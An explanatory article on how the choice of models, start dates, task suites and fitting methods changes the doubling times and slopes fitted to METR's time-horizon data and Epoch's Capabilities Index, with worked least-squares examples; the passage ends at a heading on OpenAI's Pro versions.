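# Extrapolating AI capability trends: how the choice of models, dates and curves changes the slope

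## What a capability trend line is and what its slope depends on

A capability trend line is a line fitted to the test scores of successive AI models, plotted by release date. Its slope is an estimate of how fast AI systems are improving, and forecasters extend the line to predict what later models will be able to do. To draw the line, an analyst first combines each model's results, which may come from dozens of tests, into a single number. The analyst then picks a set of models and a span of dates and fits a line through the numbers. Different choices at either step can change the slope considerably, even without new test results.

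Much of the data for this kind of forecast comes from two series of scores. METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), an organisation that tests AI systems, publishes the time horizon, which expresses a model's ability as a length of human working time. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks (standard tests) into one score.

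### The time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of AI models on 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest tasks, such as picking out the shell script from four file names, take a person about a second, and the longest take many hours. The researchers timed skilled professionals on most of the tasks and defined a task's length as the geometric mean of the successful times. For 21 tasks without such timings, they estimated the length themselves. Each model attempted each task about eight times, and each attempt was scored as a success or a failure.

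Models succeed less often as tasks get longer. METR describes the decline with a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that runs between 0 and 1:

P(success) = σ(β · (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here t is the human time for the task, and the fit finds two quantities for each AI model, h and β. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and σ(0) is 0.5. So h is the 50% time horizon: the length of task, in skilled-human time, at which the curve gives the model a 50% chance of success. The quantity β sets how steeply success falls around that point. The same curve yields a horizon for any other success rate, and METR gives the 80% time horizon as

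80% horizon = h · (1/4)^(1/β)

A model with h of 60 minutes and β of 0.8 has a predicted success rate of 75% on a 15-minute task and 25% on a four-hour task, and its 80% horizon is about 11 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to β between roughly 0.8 and 1.

Both horizons come from one curve with two parameters, so the 80% figure is not an independent check on the 50% figure. In a commentary on the limits of the measure, METR notes that a model that gets better at very long tasks can end up with a flatter curve and so a lower 80% horizon. The horizon is the amount of human labour the AI can replace at the stated success rate, and METR warns in the same commentary against reading it as the time an AI can work unattended. AI systems usually finish the tasks they solve much faster than people do. The horizon also depends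 on the kind of task. METR measured horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software work.

METR estimates each AI model's time horizon separately, so releasing a new model doesn't change the horizons of earlier ones. Those horizons change when METR changes the tasks or the method. With Time Horizon 1.1, METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks and updated the estimates for many earlier models.

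### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A single benchmark covers only a short stretch of progress. Epoch AI points out that bad and extremely bad models both score 0%, while good and extremely good ones both score 100%, so the benchmark separates models only when their scores fall in between. Models pass through that range quickly, so an analyst has to combine benchmarks of different difficulty to track progress over years.

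The ECI does this with item response theory, a method from educational testing for comparing pupils who took different exams. Epoch AI uses this formula for the score of a model on a benchmark:

expected score = σ(α · (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, which sets how quickly scores rise as capability passes the difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. In Epoch's documentation, WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. A model at 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI, and a model at 150 should score 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI. Raising the score from 20% to 80% takes about 35 index points of capability on WeirdML and about 13 on ARC-AGI.

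The fit estimates C for every model and D and α for every benchmark at the same time, so nobody sets the difficulties by hand. Models with results on several benchmarks link those benchmarks together. Suppose an old model has scores only on an easy benchmark, a new model only on a hard one, and a third model on both. The third model's two scores indicate how much harder the hard benchmark is, which puts the old and new models on one scale. The index now draws on 41 benchmarks, and a model needs at least four usable scores to be included.

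*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) sets out the original version of the method and its main weakness, which is that it assumes one number can describe a model. In the paper's data, Claude models scored higher than the fit predicted on a coding benchmark and lower than predicted on one that involves images. A specialised model can therefore look stronger or weaker depending on which benchmarks it has results for.

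Only differences between ECI scores are meaningful. Adding 100 to every capability C and every difficulty D leaves C − D unchanged, and so leaves every predicted score unchanged. Dividing all capabilities and difficulties by ten and multiplying every α by ten also leaves the predictions unchanged. The benchmark results therefore don't determine a zero point or a unit, so someone has to choose both. Ho and colleagues set the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, to zero and its slope to one, which put GPT-5 at 2.65. Epoch fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. On Epoch's scale, a gain of 10 points is half the distance between those two models. The scores don't show that GPT-5 is 15% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, because shifting the whole scale down by 100 would put the two models at 30 and 50 without changing any prediction.

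The ratio of two slopes on the same scale is meaningful because stretching the scale multiplies both by the same number, but a single slope in points per year has no absolute meaning. For a rough sense of size, Epoch AI notes that when the index launched, a gain of 5 points corresponded to about one doubling of METR's time horizon.

Old ECI scores can change even when nobody has retested the old models. New results on a benchmark change its estimated difficulty and slope, which changes the estimated capability of every model scored on it. Those changes then affect the estimates for other benchmarks. Epoch also fixes the scores of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 20 points apart, so if new data widen the estimated gap between them, Epoch rescales it to 20 points and all other models' scores move too. The shifts may be slight, but two analysts who download the ECI table in different months can get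 different trend slopes.

### From scores to a slope

Once every model has a number, the usual next step is ordinary least squares: the line that makes the sum of squared vertical distances to the points as small as possible. With release dates x in years and scores y, the slope is

b = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / Σ(x − x̄)²

where x̄ and ȳ are the averages. For the ECI, y is the score itself and b comes out in points per year. For the time horizon, y is the logarithm of the horizon, because a quantity that grows by a constant percentage makes a straight line on a logarithmic scale. With logarithms to base 2, b is the number of doublings per year. The doubling time is then 12/b months and the yearly growth factor is 2^b. (With natural logarithms the doubling time is ln 2 / b years and the growth factor e^b.) The 207-day doubling time in the original METR paper, for instance, is 1.76 doublings a year,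 or growth by a factor of 3.4. The ECI has no doubling time, as doubling a score with an arbitrary zero means nothing.

A long forecast depends far more on the slope of the line than on its height. Kwa and colleagues illustrate this with OpenAI's o1, whose 50% horizon was 39 minutes. Reaching a horizon of one working month (167 hours) would take about eight more doublings, or 4.8 years at 218 days per doubling. If all the true horizons were half as long, that date would be delayed by 0.6 years, whereas doubling the doubling time would delay it by 4.8 years.

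### Why the ends of the series weigh most

An invented series shows what changes a slope. Five models appear half a year apart, with horizons of 8, 16, 64, 64 and 128 minutes, which are 3, 4, 6, 6 and 7 doublings above one minute. The average date is 1 year after the first model, and the squared distances of the dates from that average, in years, sum to 2.5. The fitted slope is 2 doublings a year, or one doubling every six months.

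The slope b is a weighted sum of the scores, where each model's weight is (x − x̄) / Σ(x − x̄)². The last two columns of the table show the result of doubling one model's horizon and leaving the other four unchanged.

| Model | Release (years) | Horizon (minutes) | Weight | New slope (doublings a year) | New doubling time (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 8 | −0.4 | 1.6 | 7.5 |
| B | 0.5 | 16 | −0.2 | 1.8 | 6.7 |
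| C | 1 | 64 | 0 | 2.0 | 6.0 |
| D | 1.5 | 64 | 0.2 | 2.2 | 5.5 |
| E | 2 | 128 | 0.4 | 2.4 | 5.0 |

A single point's effect on the slope is called its leverage. Model C has none because it falls on the average date, so changing its score raises or lowers the whole line without tilting it. Models A and E have the most because they are furthest from that date. In a real series, the last point is the newest model, whose score is often the least certain.

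Analysts usually report the precision of a slope as its standard error:

SE(b) = s / √Σ(x − x̄)², where s² = Σ(residual²) / (n − 2)

A residual is the vertical distance of a point from the line, and n is the number of models. In the invented series, the line passes 0.2 doublings above A, B, D and E and 0.8 below C. This gives s = 0.52 and a standard error of 0.33 doublings a year. With five points, the 95% interval extends 3.18 standard errors to each side, from 0.96 to 3.04 doublings a year. Although the series looks fairly tidy on a chart, the interval for its doubling time runs from just under 4 months to 12.5 months.

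The fitting window, the span between the first and last release dates in the fit, affects the standard error through the sum under the root. Halving the window while keeping the same number of models doubles the standard error. In practice, half the window also holds about half the models, so the standard error nearly triples.

Short windows can also disagree with one another. Models A, B, D and E lie exactly on a line of two doublings a year, and C scored one doubling above that line. A fit to A, B and C alone gives a slope of 3 and a doubling time of 4 months, while a fit to C, D and E gives a slope of 1 and a doubling time of 12 months. An analyst who compared the two fits would report that progress had slowed to a third of its former rate, but the apparent slowdown comes entirely from C. C did not affect the slope in the full window. In the short windows, its high score steepens the first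 fit, where it is the last point, and flattens the second, where it is the first.

### What the error bars cover

Published intervals around a trend can reflect error in each model's score, the scatter of models around the line, or the analyst's choices. Few intervals cover all three, and it is often unclear from a chart which ones a shaded band includes.

Score error comes from testing a model on a limited set of tasks. METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The interval extends 1.4 doublings below the estimate and 2.1 above it. If model E in the invented series had an interval of that width, its score error alone could put the doubling time anywhere between 4.2 and 8.4 months. Epoch AI gives o1-mini an ECI score of 136.6, with a 90% interval from 133.0 to 138.0. Epoch fixes the scores of Claude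 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, so those two have no interval, and the intervals of all other models describe their position relative to the pair.

Much of the error in horizons is common to all models. For example, a suite that happens to contain easy tasks raises every horizon. If it raises them all by the same factor, every point on the logarithmic scale moves up by the same distance and the slope does not change. Kwa and colleagues are therefore more confident in the slope than in any one model's horizon. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis, supports this view. It carried the uncertainty in the human task times through the whole calculation, which widened the intervals around the horizons by 14% but changed the doubling time by less than 10% in every variant.

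An error that grows with task length does change the slope. METR's commentary credits Tom Cunningham, a colleague of its author, with observing that most of the longer tasks have no human timings, so consistently misjudging their length could distort the measured acceleration in 2025. In the invented series, if the true horizons above one hour were half as long as stated, models C, D and E would each drop by one doubling, and the doubling time would rise from 6 months to 8.6.

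Scatter would remain even if every score were exact, because developers release models at irregular intervals and some models are better than others of their time. The standard error formula uses the residuals to account for this scatter and for any score error that is independent from one model to the next, but it does not include a shared error that tilts the line. METR's main interval for the doubling time covers nearly the opposite. METR calculates it with a bootstrap, which repeats the fit on thousands of random resamples of the data. The bootstrap resamples families of similar tasks, then tasks, then attempts, but keeps the same set of AI models, so the interval leaves out the chance that a slightly different set of releases would have given a different slope. Kwa and colleagues resampled the models as well, but in a separate sensitivity analysis.

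No standard error covers the analyst's choices, so the only way to learn their effect is to choose differently and fit again. Some of these choices affect the scores. In March 2026 METR corrected a setting in its logistic fit, which lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and those of earlier models by less. A 20% cut to model E alone would lengthen the invented doubling time from 6.0 to 6.4 months. The vertical scale is also a choice. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimated how difficulty for AI models rises with human time, without assuming a straight line on the logarithmic scale, and found that it barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and cover the same distance on METR's chart.

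The remaining choices in fitting the trend line are which dates to cover, which models to include, whether to fit one slope to models trained in different ways, and whether to use a straight line or a curve. These choices can change the slope by more than its published uncertainty interval, because that interval is calculated with the choices held fixed.

The choice of models, dates and curves also affects what counts as slow progress. A behind-trend period is a stretch in which new models score below the fitted line, whether or not the underlying growth rate has changed. A plateau is a lasting fall in the underlying growth rate to near zero. An analyst who had fitted a line to models A, B and C would have expected horizons of about 160 minutes for D and 460 minutes for E. The actual horizons were 64 and 128 minutes, far below the line, and D showed no gain over C. Yet growth from A and B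 to D and E had stayed at two doublings a year.

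## METR's time horizon: three doubling times from one dataset

METR's time horizon data give a doubling time of about 196, 131 or 89 days, depending on whether the series starts in 2019, 2023 or 2024. The doubling time already depended on the start date when METR first published the trend. The March 2025 version of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al.) reported a doubling time of 212 days for models released from 2019 to early 2025, with a 95% interval from 171 to 249 days. A later version, which added OpenAI's o3, reported 207 days. For models from 2023 onwards, tested without the shortest tasks, the doubling time was 191 days in the March version and 172 days in the later one. For models from 2024 alone, it was about three months.

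If o3 accounts for the whole difference between the two versions, it shortened the doubling time fitted to six years of data by 2% and the one fitted to two years by 10%. o3 was at or near the end of both series, but the shorter series had far less data, so a single model could change its slope more.

### Why METR added older models and shorter tasks

In exploratory work, METR tested nine models from 2023 and 2024 on HCAST and RE-Bench. HCAST is a collection of software tasks that take people from a minute to about 30 hours, and RE-Bench consists of seven machine learning research problems of about eight hours each. The time horizon doubled roughly every six months. Only two of the models, the March and November versions of GPT-4, dated from 2023, so they largely determined the early end of the trend line. Without them, the doubling time fell to about three months. Kwa and colleagues concluded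 that no extrapolation from these data would be robust.

Older models would have made the trend estimate more stable, but the HCAST tasks were too hard for them. GPT-3 solved none and GPT-3.5 solved 1%, and METR could not estimate a horizon by fitting a logistic curve to a model that fails every task. METR therefore wrote 66 single-step tasks, called Software Atomic Actions, that take a person between 1 and 30 seconds. GPT-2 solved 40% of them, GPT-3 65% and GPT-3.5 95%, so METR could estimate a horizon for each model and start the series in 2019. The researchers wrote the tasks before seeing any AI attempts at them, which kept them from picking tasks that would produce a smooth trend.

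The longer window makes the slope more precise, but it gives the most leverage to GPT-2 and GPT-3, which were measured with a different kind of test. METR employees timed themselves on the short tasks, whereas outside contractors worked on the longer ones. Some short tasks are multiple-choice questions that a model has a 25% chance of guessing correctly, although Kwa and colleagues found that this does not meaningfully affect the results. They also found that success rates dropped abruptly at one minute, where the short tasks end and HCAST begins. In an extreme case, GPT-3.5 fell from 95% to 1%. If the short tasks are easier for AI models than their length suggests, the oldest horizons are too long and the six-year line is too flat.

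### The January 2026 estimates

In January 2026 METR recalculated the trend with its enlarged task suite, Time Horizon 1.1. The table lists the doubling times from both the old and new suites, with 95% intervals where METR published them.

| | Old suite | New suite |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling time, models since 2019 | 195.8 days (162–223) | 196.5 days |
| Doubling time, models since 2023 | 165.3 days (129–211) | 130.8 days (107–161) |
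| Doubling time, models since 2024 | 108.9 days | 88.6 days |
| Tasks | 170 | 228 |
| Tasks of 8 hours or more | 14 | 31 |
| Models with estimates | 33 | 14 |
| Of these, state of the art at release | 17 | 11 |

METR tested fewer models on the new suite because some were no longer available and others had been far from the frontier when they came out. It also did not retest GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, because that would have required substantial changes to the software that lets a model use tools. For the trend line since 2019, METR combined the old estimates for these three models with the new estimates for later models.

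On the new suite, the horizon grows by a factor of 3.6 a year if the series starts in 2019, 6.9 if it starts in 2023 and 17 if it starts in 2024. The published intervals for the doubling time do not include this spread, because METR calculates each one for a fixed start date. The interval for models since 2023 on the new suite ends at 161 days and does not overlap with the interval for models since 2019 on the old suite, which begins at 162. METR published no interval for the series since 2024, which has the fewest models.

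### How the new tasks tilted the line

The start date has the larger effect, but changing the tasks also shortened the doubling time since 2023 by 21%, or 26% more doublings a year. METR added 73 tasks from HCAST, removed 15 and updated 53, mostly because a description was confusing, the scoring had errors or a model could pass without doing the work. The estimated time horizon fell by 35% for the March 2023 version of GPT-4 and by 57% for the November version, GPT-4 Turbo. It rose by 55% for GPT-5 and by 11% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5.

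METR lists both an old and a new estimate for seven models, enough to show where most of the change in slope came from. A least-squares line through the seven old horizons has a doubling time of 174 days, and a line through the new ones has a doubling time of 138 days, a 21% drop that matches the one in METR's own fits. In the table below, each revision's effect on the slope is the change in the model's horizon, measured in doublings, times the model's weight in the fit.

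| Model | Release | Old horizon (minutes) | New horizon (minutes) | Change (doublings) | Weight | Effect on slope (doublings a year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5.4 | 3.5 | −0.63 | −0.288 | +0.180 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | November 2023 | 8.5 | 3.6 | −1.24 | −0.179 | +0.222 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 56 | 60 | +0.10 | 0.040 | +0.004 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 94 | 121 | +0.36 | 0.064 | +0.023 |
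| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 86 | 101 | +0.23 | 0.081 | +0.019 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 138 | 214 | +0.63 | 0.116 | +0.073 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 289 | 320 | +0.15 | 0.166 | +0.024 |

The slope rises from 2.10 to 2.65 doublings a year, and revisions to the two GPT-4 versions account for nearly three quarters of the increase. METR's estimate for GPT-4 fell by 0.63 doublings and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by the same amount, but the GPT-4 revision changed the slope two and a half times as much because GPT-4's date is further from the average. So the trend became faster mainly because METR lowered its estimates for models more than two years old.

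METR attributes the revised horizons mainly to the new tasks and to random variation between runs. It had also moved its tests to different software, which made a small difference for some models. The software change cannot explain the 35% fall for GPT-4, because METR ran GPT-4 on the old software both times. Fithian found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI models, which may explain the size of the GPT-4 revisions. In that range, a slight change in a model's success rate can greatly change its fitted horizon.

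The doubling time since 2019 hardly changed. The GPT-4 versions lie close to the average date of a series that long, so they have little effect on its slope, and the three oldest models kept their old scores. The new points fit a straight line slightly less well than the old ones.

The revised doubling time of 131 days is just inside the old interval of 129 to 211 days. METR points out that this is weak reassurance, because the interval reflects how far the result might move with an entirely new set of tasks, but the two suites share 155 tasks, some of them updated. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty and so measure a slightly different trend. It had no rigid rule for selecting tasks, and it considers the new suite an improvement overall.

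An earlier test by Kwa and colleagues shows how much the choice of tasks can change the slope. They calculated horizons for six models, from GPT-4 Turbo to o1, on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs with annotators' estimates of how long each would take to fix. The doubling time was about 70 days, against 104 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks. The annotators appear to have underestimated the easiest bugs. When METR had people fix four bugs labelled as taking under 15 minutes, the typical time was 33 minutes, but the calculation had assumed 3.9. Weak models solve mostly easy bugs, so the error shortened their horizons the most. Claude 3 Opus had a horizon of 0.8 minutes on SWE-bench Verified and 6.4 minutes on METR's tasks, while o1 had horizons of 51 and 39 minutes respectively.

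Errors in timing the longest tasks would also change the slope, and people have completed only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more under METR's timing procedure. In the reanalysis, ErnestScribbler describes another possible bias but could not test for it. If METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, it would underestimate how long those tasks take a typical professional. METR's estimates of the newest models' horizons would then be too short, and actual growth would be faster than METR reports.

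### Two versions of GPT-4 as the starting point

The January estimates also show how much a few months' difference in the starting date can change the doubling time. OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023 and GPT-4 Turbo on 6 November 2023. Their horizons on the new suite are 3.5 and 3.6 minutes, a negligible difference given intervals that run from 1.6 to about 7 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5, released on 24 November 2025, has a horizon of 320 minutes.

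From GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5, the horizon grew by a factor of 91 (6.51 doublings) in 986 days, or one doubling every 151 days. From GPT-4 Turbo to Claude Opus 4.5, it grew by a factor of 89 (6.47 doublings) in 749 days, or one doubling every 116 days. The growth is nearly the same, but starting from GPT-4 adds 237 days in which the horizon barely changed. As a result, the horizon grows by a factor of 5.3 per year when measured from GPT-4 and 8.9 when measured from GPT-4 Turbo.

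The choice of starting model affects the seven-model fit as well as the two-point lines. The fit's doubling time is 138 days with GPT-4 included and 113 days without it. The effect is also large compared with the uncertainty in the newest score, Claude Opus 4.5's, which has an interval of 170 to 729 minutes. Even at 170 minutes, the line from GPT-4 Turbo has a doubling time of 135 days, shorter than the 151 days for the line from GPT-4 to the central estimate.

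Nothing in the data makes either model the natural starting point. An analyst who wants the pace since GPT-4 would begin in March 2023, and one who wants the most recent two years would begin with GPT-4 Turbo. METR's series since 2024 is much steeper than its series since 2023, partly because it leaves out the eight flat months.

Starting the trend line at either version of GPT-4 also gives more weight to growth that may have been easier to achieve than the rest. Of the 6.5 doublings from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5, 3.1, or nearly half, lie between 3.5 and 30 minutes, within the range where Fithian found little change in difficulty. Those doublings make up a smaller share of the growth measured from GPT-2.

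### Three years ahead

The doubling times of 196 and 89 days differ by a factor of 2.2, but the difference compounds when they are extrapolated. Over three years, a horizon that doubles every 196 days grows about 48-fold (5.6 doublings), while one that doubles every 89 days grows about 5,000-fold (12.3 doublings). The table starts from Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of 320 minutes in November 2025 and counts a working month as 167 hours.

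| Doubling time | Growth over three years | Horizon in November 2028 | Horizon reaches one working month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 196 days | 48-fold | 256 hours, or 1.5 working months | July 2028 |
| 131 days | 330-fold | 1,750 hours, or 10 working months | September 2027 |
| 89 days | 5,000-fold | 27,000 hours, or 13 working years | February 2027 |

The three projected dates for reaching a one-month horizon are within a year and a half of each other, but the three-year projections differ by a factor of about 100. The choice of start date therefore matters more the further ahead one forecasts.

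Kwa and colleagues met the same problem in 2025 when they forecast when AI would reach a one-month horizon. Their long-run trend gave an 80% interval from late 2028 to early 2031. With the 2024–2025 trend, half of the probability fell in 2027 and early 2028. They had much less confidence in the faster trend because it rested on only six models. Both forecasts assumed that the chosen rate would continue, so neither range accounts for a later change in the rate.

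### The newest doubling time

METR continues the series on its web page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. According to Metavert's online reference page *METR Benchmarking*, METR's data file on 6 October 2026 gave a doubling time of about 129 days for models since 2023, with a 95% interval from 104 to 158. Poleg's *The Task Horizon*, a chart drawn from METR's results, gives the same 129 days for models since 2023 and about 188 days for the whole series. The underlying file covers 26 models, the latest from April 2026.

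Both figures are slightly shorter than in January, when they were 131 and 196 days. The new releases may not explain the whole drop, because METR also corrected its statistical method in March. The 89-day figure for the series since 2024 has not had a matching update, so it still covers data only up to November 2025.

METR published its next round of measurements on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update adds tasks estimated to take people far longer than those in the earlier suite, along with more open-ended ones. A doubling time from these tasks would differ from the 129 days partly because of the new models and partly because of the new tasks, as happened in January. To separate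 the two effects, an analyst would have to fit the same models on both suites.

### A long window or a recent one

The main argument for the long window is that its estimate is more stable. The doubling time since 2019 was 196 days on both task suites, while the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days on the old suite to 89 on the new one. A short series is also more affected by a few unusual releases. GPT-4o, from May 2024, has a horizon of about 5 minutes on the new suite. The horizon doubled about every 80 days between GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and every 113 days between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. Each of these rates is again based on only two points, but they suggest that the 89-day figure depends heavily on a steep rise in 2024.

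A long window also suits a forecaster who expects the faster growth to be temporary. Kwa and colleagues thought new training methods might have given models a one-time boost in 2024 and 2025, but they considered a lasting increase in the growth rate more likely.

If the growth rate did change in 2024, a line that begins in 2019 averages the old rate with the new one and will respond only slowly as new models come out. The oldest points are also the least comparable with the newest. They depend heavily on tasks of a few seconds, and METR never retested those models on the new suite, so the 196-day figure is steady partly because their scores could not change. In 2025, o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were already above the long-run line. Kwa and colleagues found the gap hard to distinguish from noise, but it remained when they changed the scoring method.

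The series since 2023 is sometimes a convenient compromise, and it has a published interval, unlike the series since 2024. But it averages eight flat months in 2023 with much faster growth afterwards, so its doubling time of about 130 days may not match the pace in either period.

For a forecast of up to a year, the recent windows are the better choice, because they follow the newest models more closely and an error in the slope has little time to grow. Over three years, the 89-day slope is much harder to defend. The data since 2024, from GPT-4o to Claude Opus 4.5, cover about six doublings in a year and a half, and a three-year projection adds another twelve.

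## Which models are counted: record-setters, named releases and a fit to GPT models only

The slope of a trend line also depends on which models the analyst includes. In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, a paper mainly about economic growth and the risks of AI, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) used METR's time horizon data to project AI capabilities to 2030. They used the projection to support their claim that society may underestimate the speed of change. Their chart shows all 32 models in their copy of METR's data, but they fitted the line to only the ten with "gpt" in their names. From that fit, they estimated that the 80% time horizon doubles about every seven months. Treating a longer horizon as a proportional gain in capability, they expect AI in 2030 to be roughly 5,000 times as capable as GPT-4 and 200 times as capable as GPT-5.

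The filter removed all 17 models from other companies, including every Claude model. It also removed five OpenAI models: o1-preview, o1, o3, o4-mini and GPT-3, which appears in the data as davinci-002. But it kept gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) that was well behind OpenAI's best. Its 50% horizon is 42 minutes, compared with 137 minutes for GPT-5, which came out two days later. Four of the ten remaining models are versions of GPT-4 released over 13 months, all with horizons between 5 and 9 minutes.

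### Refitting METR's data

The filter had little effect on the published doubling time. O'Neill and colleagues also fitted all 32 models and found a doubling time of 6.8 months (95% interval 6.0 to 7.8). The table below repeats the comparison for 50% horizons, using least-squares fits to results from METR's first task suite, republished by Epoch AI. Every fit uses METR's release dates and ends on 19 November 2025, like the original.

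| Models in the fit | Number since 2019 | Doubling time (days) | Number since 2023 | Doubling time (days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "gpt" in the name | 10 | 211 | 8 | 184 |
| All OpenAI models | 15 | 206 | 12 | 173 |
| All models | 32 | 206 | 29 | 165 |
| Record-setters only | 16 | 200 | 13 | 174 |

Over the long window, the four doubling times are within 6% of one another. GPT-2 is in every selection and has so much leverage that the choice of other models hardly changes the slope. In the ten-model fit, it accounts for 61% of the sum of squared distances from the average date. By the end of 2030, the horizon would grow about 460-fold on the GPT-only line and 530-fold on the line through all 32 models.

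Restricting the fit to GPT models matters more for the trend since 2023. The corresponding growth is about 1,100-fold on the GPT-only line and 2,600-fold on the line through all models. Much of the difference comes from gpt-oss-120b, a weak model near the end of the series. Without it, the GPT-only doubling time falls from 184 to about 170 days. Keeping it but adding back the four o-series models lowers the doubling time to 173 days.

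Adding a single new release can change the doubling time as much as changing the filter does. Including Claude Opus 4.5, which came out five days after the last model in the table, shortens the record-setters' doubling time since 2023 from 174 to 166 days, close to the 165 days that METR published.

The choice of release dates also affects the slope. METR dates GPT-2 to February 2019, GPT-3.5 to March 2022 and GPT-4o to May 2024, when the models first appeared. Epoch AI uses the dates of the versions tested, which are six to 18 months later. With Epoch's dates, the long-run doubling time falls from 211 to 193 days for the GPT-only fit and from 206 to 192 days for all 32 models, a bigger change than any in the table's long-run column. Epoch's dates also put GPT-3.5 after GPT-4, so it would no longer count as a record-setter.

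### Epoch's four ways of preparing a series

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) prepared each set of scores in four ways to check that its findings did not depend on which models were selected.

The first version is the frontier series, which includes only models that scored higher than every earlier model when they came out. It leaves out small, cheap and trailing models, so releasing more or fewer of them cannot directly change the trend line. Epoch and METR both normally use this version.

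The second version consists of the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, without minor variants. It includes them whatever their scores, so disappointing releases stay in the series. However, the selection depends on how the three companies name their products, and it would miss a record set by any other company.

The third version uses the best score available on each day, which weights each record by how long it stood. GPT-4 led the ECI for 352 days, so it supplies 352 values here but only one point in the frontier series. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead has changed hands 17 times since then, with a median stay at the top of about seven weeks. The recent period therefore has far more influence on the fit in the frontier series than the year after GPT-4 does.

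The fourth version also has daily values but draws a straight line from each record to the next. This corrects for changes in how often companies release models. Suppose that capability inside the laboratories rises steadily by 12 points a year. If a new model comes out once a year, the best available model is on average 6 points behind the laboratories. With monthly releases, the average lag is half a point. Switching from yearly to monthly releases would raise the daily best by an extra 5.5 points, even though research had not sped up. The interpolated series would rise by 12 points a year throughout.

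Epoch AI compared eight curves and reports that its broad conclusions held under all four versions. This is evidence that progress sped up on most of its measures, but the four versions can still give different slopes. For the ECI from September 2024 to June 2026, the slopes happen to be close. The 13 record-setters in Epoch AI's September 2026 data give 14.2 points a year, the daily best gives 14.7 and the interpolated values give 13.9.

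The daily values add no information, though. The usual standard error formula would treat all 636 as independent measurements when they come from only 13 scores, so the resulting interval would be much too narrow.

### Why records overstate progress

A record score is partly luck, because among equally capable models whose scores have random errors, the highest score probably belongs to one with a positive error. If the errors are normally distributed, the expected maximum is 0.56 standard deviations above the true value for two models and 1.54 above it for ten. If the number of contenders stays at ten, every record is too high by about the same amount and the slope is unaffected. If it rises from two to ten during the fitting window, the records rise by almost one standard deviation without any improvement in the models, which makes the slope too steep.

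The effect on the ECI is modest. Epoch AI gives GPT-5.4 a 90% interval from 154.6 to 158.4, or a standard deviation of about 1.1 points. Going from two contenders to ten would add about 1.1 points, roughly a month of progress at the recent rate. That hardly matters in a fit over two years, but it could distort a comparison between consecutive quarters.

In METR's series, the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 corresponds to a standard deviation of about half a doubling, so the same increase in contenders could add as much as half a doubling. The real effect is probably smaller, because error shared by all models doesn't affect which one scores highest.

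The number of models competing for first place has probably grown. When OpenAI released GPT-5 Pro in October 2025, it ranked first of the 143 models that Epoch AI tracked, and Epoch's page for GPT-5 Pro later listed 242 models. Most of these were never likely to set a record, so the total is only a rough guide to how many were competing.

The other bias is that a series of records cannot fall. The version of GPT-4 that OpenAI released in June 2023 has an ECI score of 121.9, more than four points below the original from March. GPT-5.1 scores slightly below GPT-5. Neither of the lower-scoring models appears in the frontier series. Some of these declines are measurement error, but an analyst who removes every decline will tend to find growth even where there is none.

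If ten models of identical capability were released one after another, about three of them would set a record on average, counting the first. With an error of 1.1 points per score, the final record would average about 1.7 points above the true level. The frontier series would leave out the other seven models, whose scores would show that capability had not changed.

A pause in records does not lower the slope either, because models that set no record are left out of the fit. Epoch AI's September analysis used scores downloaded on 1 September 2026, but the latest record-setter was Claude Fable 5, from 9 June. About twenty models came out in between. Two of the strongest, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, scored roughly two points below the extended trend line. That was within Epoch's 90% prediction interval, so these scores alone did not indicate a slowdown. But the slope would have been the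 same if both models had scored ten points lower.

The daily best does respond slowly to a pause. Extending the series to 1 September lowers its slope only from 14.7 to 14.5 points a year. To detect slower progress early, an analyst has to look at new models that fail to set records.

### OpenAI's Pro versions

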